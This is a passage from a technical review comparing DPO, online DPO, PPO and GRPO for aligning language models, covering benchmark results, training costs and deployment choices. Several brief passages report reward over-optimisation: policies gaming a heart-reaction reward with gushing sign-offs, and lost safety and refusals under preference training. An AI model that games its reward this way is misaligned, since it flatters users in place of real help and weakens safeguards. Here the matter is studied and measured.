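Tang and colleagues also looked for stored data that would work better. Pairs with a big difference in quality didn't help if both answers came from well-trained online policies. It helped more if at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the preferred answer in each pair raises DPO's win rate a good deal. But Pan and colleagues used models ten times larger and pairs from a different source, and nobody has run both tests on the same model.

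The policies were T5 models, which are small and old, and the golden model judged answers to prompts from the training data. A newer experiment with the ordinary DPO loss points the same way. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one reward model, either for three epochs on stored answers or for three rounds with new answers each time:

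| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97 | 52.46 |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.26 | 57.16 |
| DPO after one round | 39.83 | 53.62 |
| DPO after two rounds | 43.16 | 54.87 |
| DPO after three rounds | 45.44 | 55.54 |

Fresh answers added about 4 points to the win rate, but offline DPO alone achieved more than two thirds of the total gain. Offline DPO also scored higher on TruthfulQA. In results averaged over five runs on forum-post summaries, offline DPO peaked after the first epoch and then got worse, while DPO with fresh answers kept improving for five rounds.

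Kim and colleagues explain this through coverage. A slightly better policy writes answers closer to the ideal ones, so comparisons between those answers are more informative, and the next policy improves again. They prove that in a simplified model the error shrinks by a constant factor each round if each batch is large enough. In the worst case, a method limited to answers from the starting policy needs four times as many comparisons to halve its error. The proof assumes that the labels follow the true preferences, which a reward model's labels only approximate.

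### When freshness matters, and when it doesn't

The benefit of fresh answers depends on how far the policy has to move from the reference model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the answer. In one task, shorter was always better, so the best answers were ones the reference model almost never gave. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the reference model produced very often. A third task also rewarded short answers, but its preference data resembled the reference model's answers much less than the first task's did.

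One experiment varied freshness in PPO by changing the number of answers generated at once from 64 to 256, while each training step still used 64. With the larger batches, later steps used answers from a slightly outdated policy. Fresher answers gave faster progress and better final results in both tasks that rewarded short answers, with the largest differences on the skewed data. They made almost no difference when the ideal length was the average, where stored data would already contain plenty of good answers.

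Tajwar and colleagues separated the effect of fresh answers from that of the negative gradient, their term for training that actively lowers the probability of bad answers. DPO and PPO both do this, but imitating the preferred answers doesn't. Even without fresh answers, DPO beat imitation on both tasks with short ideal answers and on two general preference datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

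In the short-answer tasks, DPO on fresh answers learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO, fresh imitation or PPO. A DPO pair gives a strong, steady signal about which way to adjust the model, while PPO's estimates are noisier. When the ideal answer was of average length, all the methods did about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues caution that DPO with fresh answers won't always beat PPO, and rewarding brevity is very different from judging helpfulness.

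### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta ran the experiments that come closest to measuring how much fresh answers narrow the gap. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO, which always used fresh answers. Even offline DPO learned from the starting model's own answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of freshness better than it would if offline DPO had learned from other models' answers.

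For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. DPO paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one, and skipped any prompt where the answers were all right or all wrong. The scores are average accuracies over 50 attempts at each problem:

| Training | MATH-500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
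| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO scored 4.4 points below GRPO on MATH-500, but online DPO closed the gap, scoring 0.6 points above GRPO. Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the standard errors, which are about 1 point on MATH-500 and 5 on AMC23.

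For open-ended instructions, the team took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and scored answers with Athene-RM-8B, a public reward model. They tested on AlpacaEval 2, controlling for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, each with two judges:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
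| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points and beat GRPO in three of the four columns. In the fourth, Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, GRPO led online DPO by 3.9 points and offline DPO by 16, so fresh answers closed about three quarters of the gap. Here *s* = 100 was too unstable to use. There were so few prompts that 32 steps made a full pass, so 100 steps would go through the same answers about three times.

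That small prompt set may also exaggerate the benefit of fresh answers. Training ran for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts, so each prompt came up about 48 times. Offline DPO would train on the same stored answers every time, while online DPO trained on new ones. The team kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the harm from repetition but doesn't add data for offline DPO. A fairer test would train offline DPO on many more prompts, using each one only once or twice.

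The mathematics comparison has a different flaw. Semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model along with the generator, while offline DPO kept the original reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. The instruction runs all kept the reference model fixed.

The likelihood of the chosen answers, which often falls in DPO training, didn't fall much during online and semi-online training on mathematics. Adding an SFT term, the usual remedy for this likelihood displacement, brought no benefit. Training on every pairing of correct and incorrect answers, or mixing in the GRPO loss, made no substantial difference either. If the loss were the main reason for the gap between offline DPO and GRPO, at least one of these changes should have mattered.

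*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that online DPO and repeated reward-model training give identical policies on the same data if both optimise perfectly and can represent matching solutions. Real training meets neither condition exactly, so similar results are unsurprising but not guaranteed.

GRPO also differs from PPO in having no value model, and Lanchantin and colleagues took only one step per batch, so PPO's clipping had no effect. They set the KL penalty strength to 0.001 for GRPO, and for DPO to 0.1 on mathematics and 0.01 on instructions. The two losses also use this penalty differently. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing DPO with GRPO-like methods on benchmark scores alone is often misleading, because their gradients optimise different things. Two models with equal scores could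 have moved very different distances from their starting models.

### Where fresh answers are not enough

Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO trained on new answers but still trailed PPO badly on competitive programming, where it did worse than the SFT model. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that fresh answers explain the whole gap between DPO and PPO. The mathematics results make it harder to blame the DPO loss in general, since a program also computed those rewards. Infrequent refreshes, very few correct programs to learn from, and a fixed reference model could each have contributed to the poor programming result.

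Fresh data can also fail to help when the training objective can't make use of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents designed training methods to repair known safety failures in a model. With no restrictions, their best method closed 26.4% of the gap to full safety. When they could use only SFT, the best result was 6.0% with public data and 4.5% when they could also generate data from the model itself. Adding a KL penalty to SFT, with the same free choice of data, raised the best result to 18.7%. This is consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion that new answers need a suitable loss, though the experiment didn't compare DPO with PPO.

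Shi and colleagues showed that online DPO can fall short of PPO when the policy can't represent the best solution. They also proved that a carefully chosen mix of fresh pairs may not close the gap. Some pairs in the mix come from the current policy. In the others, one answer comes from an exaggerated version of the policy and the other from a version closer to the reference model. With this mix, online DPO approximately follows the gradient of the objective it shares with PPO, but the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows or the implicit reward fits those rewards poorly. Training can then converge slowly or diverge.

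Hu and colleagues proved that DPO faces a trade-off between improving on prompts the model handles poorly and preserving performance on prompts it handles well. Their proof assumes pairs drawn from the reference model, so whether the trade-off also applies to online DPO remains open.

### Instability over many rounds

Each refresh feeds the policy's own tendencies back into its training data. Chen and colleagues analysed what happens after many rounds, mainly for IPO, and reached similar conclusions for DPO. The outcome depends on three settings: the penalty strength β, the share λ of answers that come from the current policy, and α, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how closely the reference model follows the policy.

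Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability ½ + *a*. A policy that starts almost evenly balanced among the three will keep oscillating if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With *a* at 0.3 and only fresh answers, training oscillates when the penalty β is below about 0.17 if the reference model is fixed (α = 0), or below about 0.40 if it mostly follows the policy (α = 0.9). If the reference model follows the policy completely, no penalty is strong enough to prevent oscillation. Mixing in older answers lowers λ and makes training steadier.

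When preferences are consistent, the danger is loss of variety. Kim and colleagues give the simplest version of the argument. If each round finds the ideal policy and then uses it as the next reference model, then after *K* rounds

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting policy. Ten rounds with β at 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β at 0.01. Eventually the policy gives only the highest-scoring answer. Keeping the original reference model prevents this build-up.

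In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, refreshing the reference model made training more stable. With a fixed reference model, answers under online DPO could get shorter until accuracy fell, apparently because short answers were more often correct early in training. The two results concern different time scales, as Chen and colleagues ran an idealised update for up to 3,000 rounds. They used small tables of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings, and didn't train a language model on these tables. Even so, Lanchantin and colleagues saw a related warning sign on mathematics, where the policy's choice of next word became much less varied under both online DPO and GRPO. A bonus for variety didn't reliably fix this.

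### Dependence on the scorer

Offline DPO can learn directly from human choices, which was one of the original reasons for choosing it over PPO. Online DPO loses this advantage because it learns from whatever scores the new answers, and it also takes on PPO's risk of reward over-optimisation. Picking the top answer from a larger group increases that risk, because the top score is more likely to be too high.

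Tang and colleagues found that the preference model guiding online training became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, and that win rates rose and then fell. Win rates also fell in offline training, but online training reached a higher peak before the decline.

Lanchantin and colleagues' reward model favoured long answers, and the policy's answers grew. The team compensated by correcting for length when choosing checkpoints. They also trained with online DPO on mathematics, on instructions, or on both, and GPT-4o judged the two instruction tests:

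| Online DPO training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Instructions only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, then instructions | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Instructions, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

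Training on instructions alone nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered the MATH-500 score by 12 points. The model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, 62.8 to 43.5, but solved about half as many MATH-500 problems. A developer who looked only at chat scores would have missed the drop in math. Adding problems with checkable answers prevented almost all of that drop, as did training on those problems last.

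Unlike PPO, DPO uses scores only to decide which answer is chosen and which is rejected, so an absurdly high score counts for no more than a narrow win. The result therefore depends heavily on the rule for turning scores into pairs. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), two DPO runs used the same base model, scorer and training recipe, with 4,000 pairs each. One formed its pairs using a strict pass-or-fail gate, and the other added the component scores together. On a test that allowed sixteen answers per problem, the first run scored 0.758 and the second 0.596. The evaluation also used a gate, which may have favoured the first run, but neither the loss nor the scorer can explain the difference.

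## What deployment requires and which methods developers use

Once a language model is in a product, its team deals mostly with training costs, how precisely it can steer the model, and how much work each update takes, and win rates measure none of these. PPO's reputation as the practical choice is only partly deserved. Its separate reward model gives developers more ways to steer the language model, but a PPO run costs several times as much as a DPO run, and other methods can also use a reward model.

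### What training costs

Memory is the easiest cost to compare. By a common rule of thumb, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers its weights, its gradients and the optimiser's records. A frozen network takes 2. If every network has 8 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 |
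| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 160 |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 288 |

DPO needs only 128 GB if developers compute the reference model's probabilities beforehand. The figures exclude working memory, and PPO and GRPO also need memory for a copy of the policy to generate answers.

Writing those answers takes most of the time. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs it took up more than 95% of training. They tried to speed it up by generating more answers at once, and the results show what PPO's lead over DPO costs. All four runs used Tülu 2 13B and about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs:

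| Training | Hours | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 | 61.0 |
| PPO, 64 prompts at a time | 60 | 61.7 |
| PPO, 256 prompts at a time, four answers to each | 32 | 61.4 |
| PPO, 512 prompts at a time | 12 | 61.1 |

PPO also needed a reward model, which took about 10 hours to train. Including that time, the slowest PPO run took about eight times as long as DPO, and the fastest took about two and a half times as long. The fastest run scored only a tenth of a point above DPO, so the team lost nearly all of PPO's advantage by shortening the run. These score gaps are about the size of the noise between runs. The hours are also only a rough guide to the computing each method needs, because the team used two sizes of computing cluster and doesn't say which one ran DPO.

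More recently, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computing time for each stage of training Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Every model went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO.

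| Model | DPO (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,777 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 5,706 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 9,760 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 95,900 | 145 |

The Think models' answers averaged over 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and the processors that updated the policy were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for generated text. PPO would also have needed a value model. Because the two stages served different purposes, the ratios don't show that reinforcement learning was a waste of money.

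The DPO column also leaves out the computation needed to make the preference pairs. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on older processors to generate data for several stages, and Morrison and colleagues don't report DPO's share separately. A company that already has preference pairs can skip this step.

DPO, like reinforcement learning, took the Olmo team more than one attempt. Experiments and abandoned runs made up 97% of the team's computing time for DPO and about 92% for reinforcement learning. Including those runs, DPO took 67,000 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 1.4 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $135,000 for DPO and $2.8 million for reinforcement learning.

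Reinforcement learning also takes more engineering. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe rebuilding their system to start new answers as soon as old ones finished and to update the policy without pausing generation. This more than tripled the speed, from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second, and a later repeat of the 7B Think run took 6 days instead of 15. For the 32B Think model, a full search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours of running time, although an unreliable cluster spread it over several days.

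GRPO drops PPO's value model but uses more compute to generate answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that checking answers can become the largest use of compute when the answers are programs that run slowly or must pass many tests.

### Steering with rewards or with data

A separate reward model lets developers combine goals that no single set of labels covers. For Meta's AI assistant, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to an answer with a heart, and used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. To change the balance, the team changed the weight on hearts and trained again, without collecting new labels.

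Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the heart model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, and the team relied on the reward from the separate safety model to offset those scores. Both versions trained on hearts still lost some safety, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Over-optimisation also produced answers that ended with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

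Han and colleagues had their policy generate four answers to each prompt and learn from the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty, instead of using PPO or DPO. The flexibility came from the reward models, so PPO, GRPO and online DPO can all provide it.

Developers can also replace part of the reward with rules. For Olmo 3, a program compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code against tests, and checked whether an answer met constraints such as a word limit. For general chat, another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, DPO lowered the 7B Think model's score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2. On IFBench, which uses constraints the model had not trained on, the score rose from 28.3 to 41.6.

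That reverses the pattern in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, where the reward came from a model trained on preferences and IFEval scores fell. A program that counts words checks such instructions more reliably than that kind of model does. However, Ettinger and colleagues found that training only on constraints checked this way lowered chat scores. Mixing all four kinds of task prevented this.

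With DPO, developers influence a model's behavior by choosing the preference pairs it trains on. The DPO data for Olmo 3's Think models came from 200,000 prompts, and the published list shows that 11,881 of them, about 6%, were from safety datasets. Anyone can count those pairs, read them and remove some before training. For the Instruct models, the team adjusted the lengths of the answers in the pairs to encourage brevity. Janiak and colleagues found that models trained with DPO wrote much longer answers than those trained with PPO, which suggests that adjusting for length is worthwhile.

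A fixed dataset also makes runs easier to repeat. With the same pairs, order and settings, a second DPO run should give nearly the same model. In PPO, the policy generates new training text during each run, so small differences early on change what it learns from later. Developers can save that text, but they can't review it before the run starts.

Developers can know exactly what data a DPO model trained on and still be wrong about what it learned. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on preference pairs that all ranked refusal above compliance, and the models refused less often. PPO at least applies a KL penalty to the policy's current answers at every step, which limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's loss guarantees this limit only at the ideal solution, not during training. Developers who want to know how far a DPO policy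 has moved have to sample its answers and measure the change.

### Taking in new feedback

Few users compare two answers and mark the better one. More often they click a reaction or do nothing. On Meta's assistant, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Han and colleagues used a million answers, 100,000 of which had a heart, to train a model that predicts hearts. If those 100,000 were all different, collecting them at the 0.1% rate would take about 100 million messages, too many for most small teams to use this method.

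Once a team has enough user reactions, it can train a reward model on them directly. The updated reward model can score answers to the latest prompts, including unlabelled ones, but the policy needs another training run before users see any change. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, each run took one to two days on 256 GPUs, or roughly 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours.

Han and colleagues also used the heart model to evaluate ten past versions of the assistant, none of them trained to get heart reactions. The model scored each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when users tried those versions. A team that trains with DPO could build such a model just to screen new versions before release.

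DPO needs pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so a thumbs-down alone isn't enough. Staff can correct the bad answer and use the correction as the chosen one, or the team can use KTO, which learns from single ratings. The team can then add the new data and retrain from the SFT model, which takes little enough compute to do often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes, however, that a policy's answers resemble its stored training pairs less and less as the policy changes. Restarting from the SFT model for each round of training limits this drift, but a team that later switches to a new base model will still have thousands of pairs generated by the old one.

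Training on new feedback can also make a working model worse. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a customer-support model predicted the right action 76.0% of the time after SFT. Adding DPO lowered this to 70.0%, and APO, another preference method, lowered it to 68.7%. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, which does the most harm when few answers are acceptable, since a support workflow often has only one correct next step. Training the model to imitate the correct action may be enough for tasks like this.

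### What developers say they did

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022, the year before DPO appeared. Its developers used SFT, then a reward model and PPO.

By 2024, Meta had chosen DPO for Llama 3. According to its technical report, Meta alternated SFT and DPO over several rounds and collected new preference data between them, which was closer to iterative DPO than to a single pass over an old dataset. It also used a reward model to select good answers for SFT. The report says the team tried PPO too, but found that DPO needed less compute at that scale and performed better, especially on IFEval.

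The Allen Institute's Tülu 3, also from 2024, used both methods. DPO handled general preferences, and PPO then trained the model on tasks with answers that a program could check. Olmo 3 kept this order in 2025 but replaced PPO with GRPO. Scores for the Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct model show what each stage contributed:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
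| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by about 10 points but greatly improved competition mathematics scores. The safety score fell by about 3 points under DPO and barely recovered afterward.

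Ettinger and colleagues also tested whether the DPO stage was worth including. The 7B Think model averaged 70.1 across ten tests after SFT. Adding only DPO raised the average to 72.7, adding only 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 71.9, and adding both raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from one run, so the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning may be due to chance. Still, DPO alone did at least about as well as reinforcement learning alone, which takes much more compute.

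The pairs for this DPO stage were unusually simple to make. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen answer, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team explains this by saying that the model had already learned from better examples, so it had nothing to gain from imitating these, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

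This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' experiments, where training a model to imitate the best answers gave it nearly as high a chat score as DPO did, and the quality of the rejected answers mattered little. Their starting model wrote much worse answers than the ones it learned from, which may explain the difference. A team can check which case applies to its own model by running SFT on its chosen answers and seeing whether the model improves.

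Developers of open models are still trying different combinations of methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, compares offline DPO, online DPO and a version of DPO that corrects for length, as well as ways to combine offline and online training.

Closed developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less, and usually describe the training of their leading models in general terms, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. That phrase covers PPO and many later algorithms, and it doesn't rule out a DPO stage before or after. Claims that today's best-known assistants are trained with PPO are therefore mostly guesses based on older papers.

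### Why a developer's choice proves little

Developers often settle on a training recipe that works well enough by a deadline. The Olmo team developed its data mixture for reinforcement learning on the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model because it lacked the time and computing power to test others. A company that already has a fast system for generating answers can add another round of reinforcement learning with little extra work, but other companies would have to build that system first.

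A developer may not use the method that did best in its own comparison, as the Allen Institute's work shows. Hamish Ivison, Nathan Lambert and several colleagues worked on both the 2024 study that recommended PPO with a large reward model and Olmo 3, which uses DPO for preferences. The 2024 results were sound, but PPO led by less than a point on average, and lower cost or a better way of making preference pairs can easily outweigh a lead that small.

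Meta's statement about Llama 3 is better evidence because the team tried both methods, but the report gives too little detail about the PPO runs to show how well the team tuned them. When a developer uses DPO in one training stage and reinforcement learning in the next, the model's success doesn't show that either method is better.

### Tests with real users

The best evidence would come from a company that trained the same model with DPO and with PPO, then gave each version to a random half of its users. Published tests of this kind are very rare, if any exist. Developers have published live tests, but they used them to answer other questions.

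In the most informative test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of Meta's assistant, with at least a million prompts for each. Compared with the version trained without hearts, the version that gave them a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more heart reactions, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The three differed only in that weight, so the test shows that changing a reward can change how real users respond. It doesn't compare PPO with DPO, because all three versions used the same training method. More hearts may not mean better help, since the most visible change was a bubblier tone.

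*A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) describes a two-week test on 10% of a shopping service's traffic. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with the preference method MMPO, replaced DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model. The value of sales that followed users' clicks rose 5.07%, and orders rose 3.14%. This was useful to the company because a small model costs less to run. But the two models differed in size, maker and training, so the test cannot show how much of the gain came from MMPO.

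The customer-support project mentioned above also ran live tests. These tests compared its system with human operators working alone and with an older rule-based chatbot, but not with a model trained with PPO.

### Research agents and the price of live training

Research agents are language models that search the web over many steps to answer a hard question. Online training is especially expensive for them because every practice answer requires real searches, and search companies charge for each one. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this cost before deciding how to train their own 8-billion-parameter agent.

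The team ran GRPO for 50 steps, a short run that took about a day at 20 to 30 minutes per step. The searches cost about $350 at $1 per thousand, which comes to some 350,000 searches, or 7,000 per step. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the provider's limits. The team estimates that two other research agents each used more than $2,900 of searches in training.

So Zhou and colleagues trained offline instead. After SFT on 33,000 recorded research sessions, they had the agent attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts, and the team paired the best two with the worst two, giving up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size that other researchers trained with online reinforcement learning, gives a point of comparison:

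| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO scored 1 to 4 points higher than SFT on all six tests. Each agent beat the other on three tests, but their training data differed, so the table can't show which training method is better.

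Online training can bring much larger gains. Zhou and colleagues also list scores for WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, which rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA after reinforcement learning. For a smaller agent, DeepDive-9B, reinforcement learning changed the two BrowseComp scores by less than a point. A team with the budget for the searches might gain a great deal from online training or almost nothing, and it has to run the training to find out.

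The team lists its search cost for training as zero, but that excludes the searches it ran to build the data. To get 21,000 pairs at up to four per task, the agent must have made at least 21,000 attempts. At about 11 tool calls per attempt, the average for these tasks, that is about 235,000 calls, which would cost $235 if all were searches. The search cost of building the DPO data was therefore probably not far below that of the short GRPO trial.

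DPO reduced how often the team had to pay for searches. Because it had stored the sessions, the team could try another β or fix a bug and retrain without new searches. Other researchers can do the same because the team released the data. GRPO would need new searches for every run, including trial runs.

### A worked choice

Suppose a software company wants an assistant to answer questions about billing and technical faults. It has an open model with 8 billion parameters, a few thousand dollars for computing and 20,000 preference pairs, of which 16,000 are about billing.

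The company should first read a few hundred of the pairs. Ivison and colleagues trained models on a dataset of almost exactly this size, 20,465 pairs from 2023 Chatbot Arena votes. Safety scores fell by 24.5 points with DPO and 12.4 with PPO, so switching from DPO to PPO would have avoided only about half of the drop. The company should also set aside 500 prompts and 500 pairs from each domain for testing.

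The company next runs SFT on good answers from *both* domains, which gave DPO its best scores on news in Karouzos and colleagues' experiments. It then runs DPO for one pass over the pairs, trying two values of β and three learning rates, for six runs in total. DPO for Olmo 3's 7B Think model took 286 GPU-hours on a dataset of up to 200,000 pairs, so a run on 20,000 pairs should take tens of GPU-hours, or less if the answers are short. All six runs might cost a few hundred dollars.

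For each domain separately, the company should measure:

- how often judges prefer the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's, with the order shuffled and people checking at least a hundred of the verdicts
- how often the answer is right, meaning that it states the correct refund rule or that the suggested fix works
- how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how often it refuses ordinary ones by mistake
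- the average length of the answers, and whether the chosen answers in the test pairs are losing probability

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. If the DPO model wins 63% of the time on billing and 51% on technical faults, the billing result is a real gain, but the technical one could easily be chance. The weak technical result is probably due to the data, since only a fifth of the pairs were technical. Writing more example answers and collecting another 2,000 technical pairs would be a better use of money than a new algorithm. Suppose this raises the technical win rate to 59%.

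Before paying for online training, the company can run a cheap test of whether a reward model can identify better answers. It trains the reward model on the preference pairs used for DPO, generates 16 answers to each test prompt with the DPO model, and selects the answer with the highest reward score. People then compare the selected answers with ordinary answers from the same DPO model. If they see no difference, the reward model can't identify better answers, and online training would only raise the policy's reward scores without improving its answers.

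A good result on this test is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a similar gain from PPO. When Ivison and colleagues ran it on their SFT model, picking responses with a 13B reward model raised the average score by 5.8 points, and using a 70B reward model raised it by 10.3. After PPO training, the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 4.5 points to 0.6.

The company's next step depends on what it finds:

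| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| Both domains improve, with no loss of accuracy or safety | Release the DPO model and keep collecting pairs |
| Chosen answers lose probability and new answers get worse | Remove pairs with very similar answers, add an SFT term or stop earlier |
| One domain lags behind | Add example answers and pairs from that domain |
| The reward model picks clearly better answers in both domains | Try semi-online DPO, with new answers every few steps |
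| A program can check the answers, and the model is right only some of the time | Try GRPO, with the check as the reward |
| GRPO fails because the scores are unreliable | Improve the scores, then consider PPO |

The findings can differ between domains. If the reward model ranks 74% of the billing test pairs correctly but only 56% of the technical ones, semi-online DPO makes sense only for billing. GRPO may suit technical faults better if a script can test whether a suggested configuration file works. GRPO needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. For the 7B Think model, the Olmo team had the model try each problem eight times and dropped those it solved more than five times.

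PPO comes last because it costs the most and is justified in few situations. In Zhu and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the closest match to this company's situation, PPO did far better than GRPO with an error-prone reward model but didn't improve on the starting model. If the company got the same result, it would have paid for a value model for no improvement. A short PPO run is worth the money only if the reward model has passed the picking test and cheaper online methods have proved unstable. The company should keep the result only if it beats the best DPO model by more than the margin of error in one domain and does no worse in the other.
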